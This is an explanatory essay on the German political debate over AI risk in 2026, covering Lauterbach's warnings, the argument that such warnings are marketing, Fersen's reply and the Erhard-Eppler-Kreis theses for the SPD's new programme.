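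In March, the Left had asked parliament to take the risks of AI applications to society seriously. In *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen*, Lemke, Bünger and colleagues (2026) noted that these applications were spreading into more and more areas. They focused on systems already in use, which can do harm without being superintelligent and would remain in use even if the most advanced laboratories slowed down.

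The positions of the two governing parties are less clear. Merz wants lighter rules for industrial AI, while his foreign minister wants mandatory duties for the most powerful models. The SPD is still working out its position as part of a wider rewrite of its programme.

The Bundestag's *Fachgespräch* (2026) lists an expert session on the safety of AI in the age of AI agents, organized by Lauterbach's own research committee. Agents are systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. The topic goes beyond his September warning about misuse, because agents also raise the question of control. An expert session suits the subject better than a topical debate, because members can ask specialists about the evidence.

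### What researchers made of a slowdown

The Science Media Center Germany, which gathers expert comment for journalists, had published the statements by Hagendorff, Hennig and other researchers on 14 September, eleven days before the debate. The researchers favoured regulation and evaluation, and found the risks hard to measure.

The difficulty of measuring risk matters greatly for a claim like Lauterbach's. An epidemiologist usually estimates a risk by counting cases in a population. Nobody can do this for an attack that has not happened, let alone for human extinction. Researchers can test a model's abilities, such as whether it correctly answers questions about dangerous pathogens. Such a test reveals little about how many people would try to use the answers or how many would succeed. It can also miss an ability that a more skilful tester would find.

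Without a numerical estimate of the danger, no one can say how long a pause should last, whether its benefits would outweigh the harm of delaying a useful medicine, or whether carrying on is safe. Regulation and evaluation are therefore easier to defend than either pausing or carrying on, because outside tests are worth having whether the danger is large or fairly small. A slowdown would also help if researchers used the extra time to improve the tests, but otherwise it would only postpone the problem.

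Andreas Dengel of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) is more doubtful that the danger is near. In an undated article, he described the "singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI improves itself too quickly for people to follow, as a long-term possibility. He thought it more important to ask whether machines can strengthen human values than how intelligent they will become.

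An undated judgement like this is weak evidence about late 2026, and Lauterbach's warning about terrorists could stand even if Dengel is right.

The argument reached a wider audience on 20 October, when an ethicist, a digital expert and the AI researcher Hans Uszkoreit debated the risks on Markus Lanz's television talk show. The Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger ran an article headlined *Ist KI schon superintelligent?* ("Is AI already superintelligent?"). A system can beat every human at mathematics or programming without being superintelligent, and for safety, the tasks it can do matter more than whether it is called superintelligent.

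### Are the warnings marketing?

Many Germans who distrust the warnings suspect they are a sales pitch. *Die Verwechslung von Warnung und Werbung* (Fersen, 2026) traces the idea to a June 2023 comment on netzpolitik.org, which described AI hype as the best marketing technology companies could wish for. On this view, anyone who warns of a superhuman AI also tells investors that a company is about to build one. Fersen notes that three years later, two critics of AI were still asking in the German edition of *MIT Technology Review* whether the announced breakthroughs were real progress or just marketing.

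Dengel describes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as a businessman as well as a researcher, and says that his statements shape expectations and attract investment.

The companies' calls for regulation complicate this suspicion, because rules could cost them money. In *Was steckt hinter dem Ruf nach einer Verlangsamung der KI-Entwicklung?*, the Weizenbaum-Institut interviews Sebastian Koth, who studies how digital markets emerge, about this apparent contradiction and the political and economic interests behind the calls.

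Strict rules can protect the companies that are already ahead, because safety tests and paperwork cost a large company a smaller share of its income than a start-up. A general slowdown would also give rivals less chance to overtake them. And a company that helps write the rules may hope to avoid harsher ones.

There is also a more innocent explanation. A company may honestly think that development is too fast but fear losing customers to a competitor if it slows down alone. It would then ask for rules that bind everybody, which is roughly what the head of Anthropic did in September. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would ask for the same thing, so the details of a proposal are more revealing than the call for rules. A company takes a real risk if it supports independent tests that could stop its own next model, but gives up very little if it supports duties it already fulfils.

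None of this settles whether the warnings are true. A drug company profits if doctors believe its drug works, which is a good reason to demand an independent trial but no evidence that the drug is useless. Similarly, an AI company's interest in looking powerful is a reason to let outsiders test its models.

Lauterbach has no AI model to sell, so the suspicion that such warnings are marketing does not fit him well. A critic could still say that politicians gain attention from alarming statements, and that the chair of a research committee has an interest in making research look urgent. Those motives would again be a reason to check his claims, but they would not show that he is wrong.

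### Fersen's reply

Axel Fersen writes for the Erhard-Eppler-Kreis, a group that takes part in the SPD's internal debates and is named after a Social Democratic development minister. In his October essay, he disputed the suspicion that the warnings serve to raise AI companies' share prices. He agreed that companies use superintelligence as a promise, citing Mark Zuckerberg's July 2025 announcement that Meta would bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. But if the warnings really raised share prices, he argued, the industry would have to encourage them as much as it could, and instead it fights them.

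Fersen supports this with examples from the United States:

- The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that the debate about AI risk had become a "cult", and that many of those who gave warnings were paid to do so.
- In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear in order to shape regulation in its own favour. The company had supported a transparency law in California.
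- Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set up a campaign network in August 2025 with $100 million for candidates friendly to AI.
- Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that no new laws were needed.

Fersen concludes that Germans who dismiss the warnings as company advertising are unintentionally speaking the language of those who want to speed AI up.

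Fersen is right that the marketing theory cannot explain everything. A company that wanted to spread fear of AI would be unlikely to pay to elect politicians who oppose regulating it. But AI companies do not all act alike. Heads of AI companies were asking for control and slower development in September, weeks before Fersen published his essay, and Anthropic, his own example, supported a law. Nvidia earns money from every new data centre, so Huang has different interests from a developer who worries about being overtaken. The warnings may well help some companies and hurt others.

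An argument is not wrong just because Andreessen uses it. Sceptics in Germany may share his suspicion of the companies' motives and still want much stricter rules than he does. For example, a person can think that talk of superintelligence is exaggerated and still want the state to regulate AI in hospitals.

Fersen's better evidence comes from people with no obvious product to sell. He cites Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, and Yoshua Bengio, who founded a non-profit organisation for safe AI in 2025. Both signed a call in October 2025 for a conditional ban on developing superintelligence, much like the one PauseAI Germany demands. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist and an unlikely promoter of Silicon Valley, signed it too. Fersen adds that 64 percent of Americans opposed building superintelligence until science had shown it to be safe and controllable.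 That figure comes from a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call, and it measures public opinion rather than the level of danger.

Hinton's sincerity makes his view worth hearing, but it doesn't make it correct. Lauterbach was presumably sincere too when he promised a patient record without residual risk. Fersen quotes Hinton's words at the Nobel banquet: "We have no idea whether we can stay in control." Hinton was admitting ignorance, which is serious coming from someone who knows the field so well, but he was not estimating how likely a loss of control is.

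Fersen is more careful on this point in a later essay, where he says the dispute is about a possible future. He also notes that nobody has tested a safety design for a superintelligence in practice. This is a better argument than the one about Andreessen, because it concerns the technology and would hold no matter who argued it.

### The SPD's new programme

Fersen's group also wants to change the position of Lauterbach's party, the SPD. The party is writing a new basic programme, which should last about a decade, to replace the Hamburg Programme of 2007. On 30 September the Erhard-Eppler-Kreis contributed ten theses on AI, published in Blog der Republik as *Zehn Thesen zur Künstlichen Intelligenz für das neue sozialdemokratische Grundsatzprogramm* (2026). The party has not adopted these proposals.

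The group wants the programme to treat AI as one of the basic questions of the century. It argues that AI is the first invention to automate mental work such as analysis, planning and judgement, whereas earlier machines replaced physical strength. It warns that decisions people have always made themselves could pass to algorithms that nobody can inspect and that could be manipulated. It demands strict, binding regulation with democratic legitimacy. It wants to apply a principle from the Hamburg Programme that not every invention is progress and that each must prove its use for people's freedom, dignity, security and life together.

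Lauterbach could agree with much of this. The group also hopes that AI will detect diseases earlier and speed up the development of medicines, as he promised when he was minister, and it says these benefits will only come if the serious risks stay under control. But in its first thesis, the group writes that anyone who treats AI merely as a matter of innovation or Germany's economic position has not understood how far its effects reach, a criticism that could apply to his more recent remarks. The group cares most about who owns the systems, sets their goals and takes the profits. Lauterbach raised part of this question in November when he complained about American providers, but he did so on behalf of German industry. A German company with a powerful model would resolve his complaint about dependence, but the group would also want voters to have some control over what the company did.

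The group's figures also raise a problem for his demand for investment. It puts this year's data-centre spending by just four companies at nearly $700 billion, more than the German federal budget of about €500 billion in 2025. Matching even a tenth of that spending would take more than a tenth of the budget, so the SPD would have to decide what to cut or how much to borrow.

The group also demands regulation, which is cheaper, but most of the companies it worries about are American. A German party programme cannot bind them, so the SPD would have to rely on the EU. Fersen expects the American dispute over AI to reach Europe in 2027, when the party may still be arguing about its own answer.
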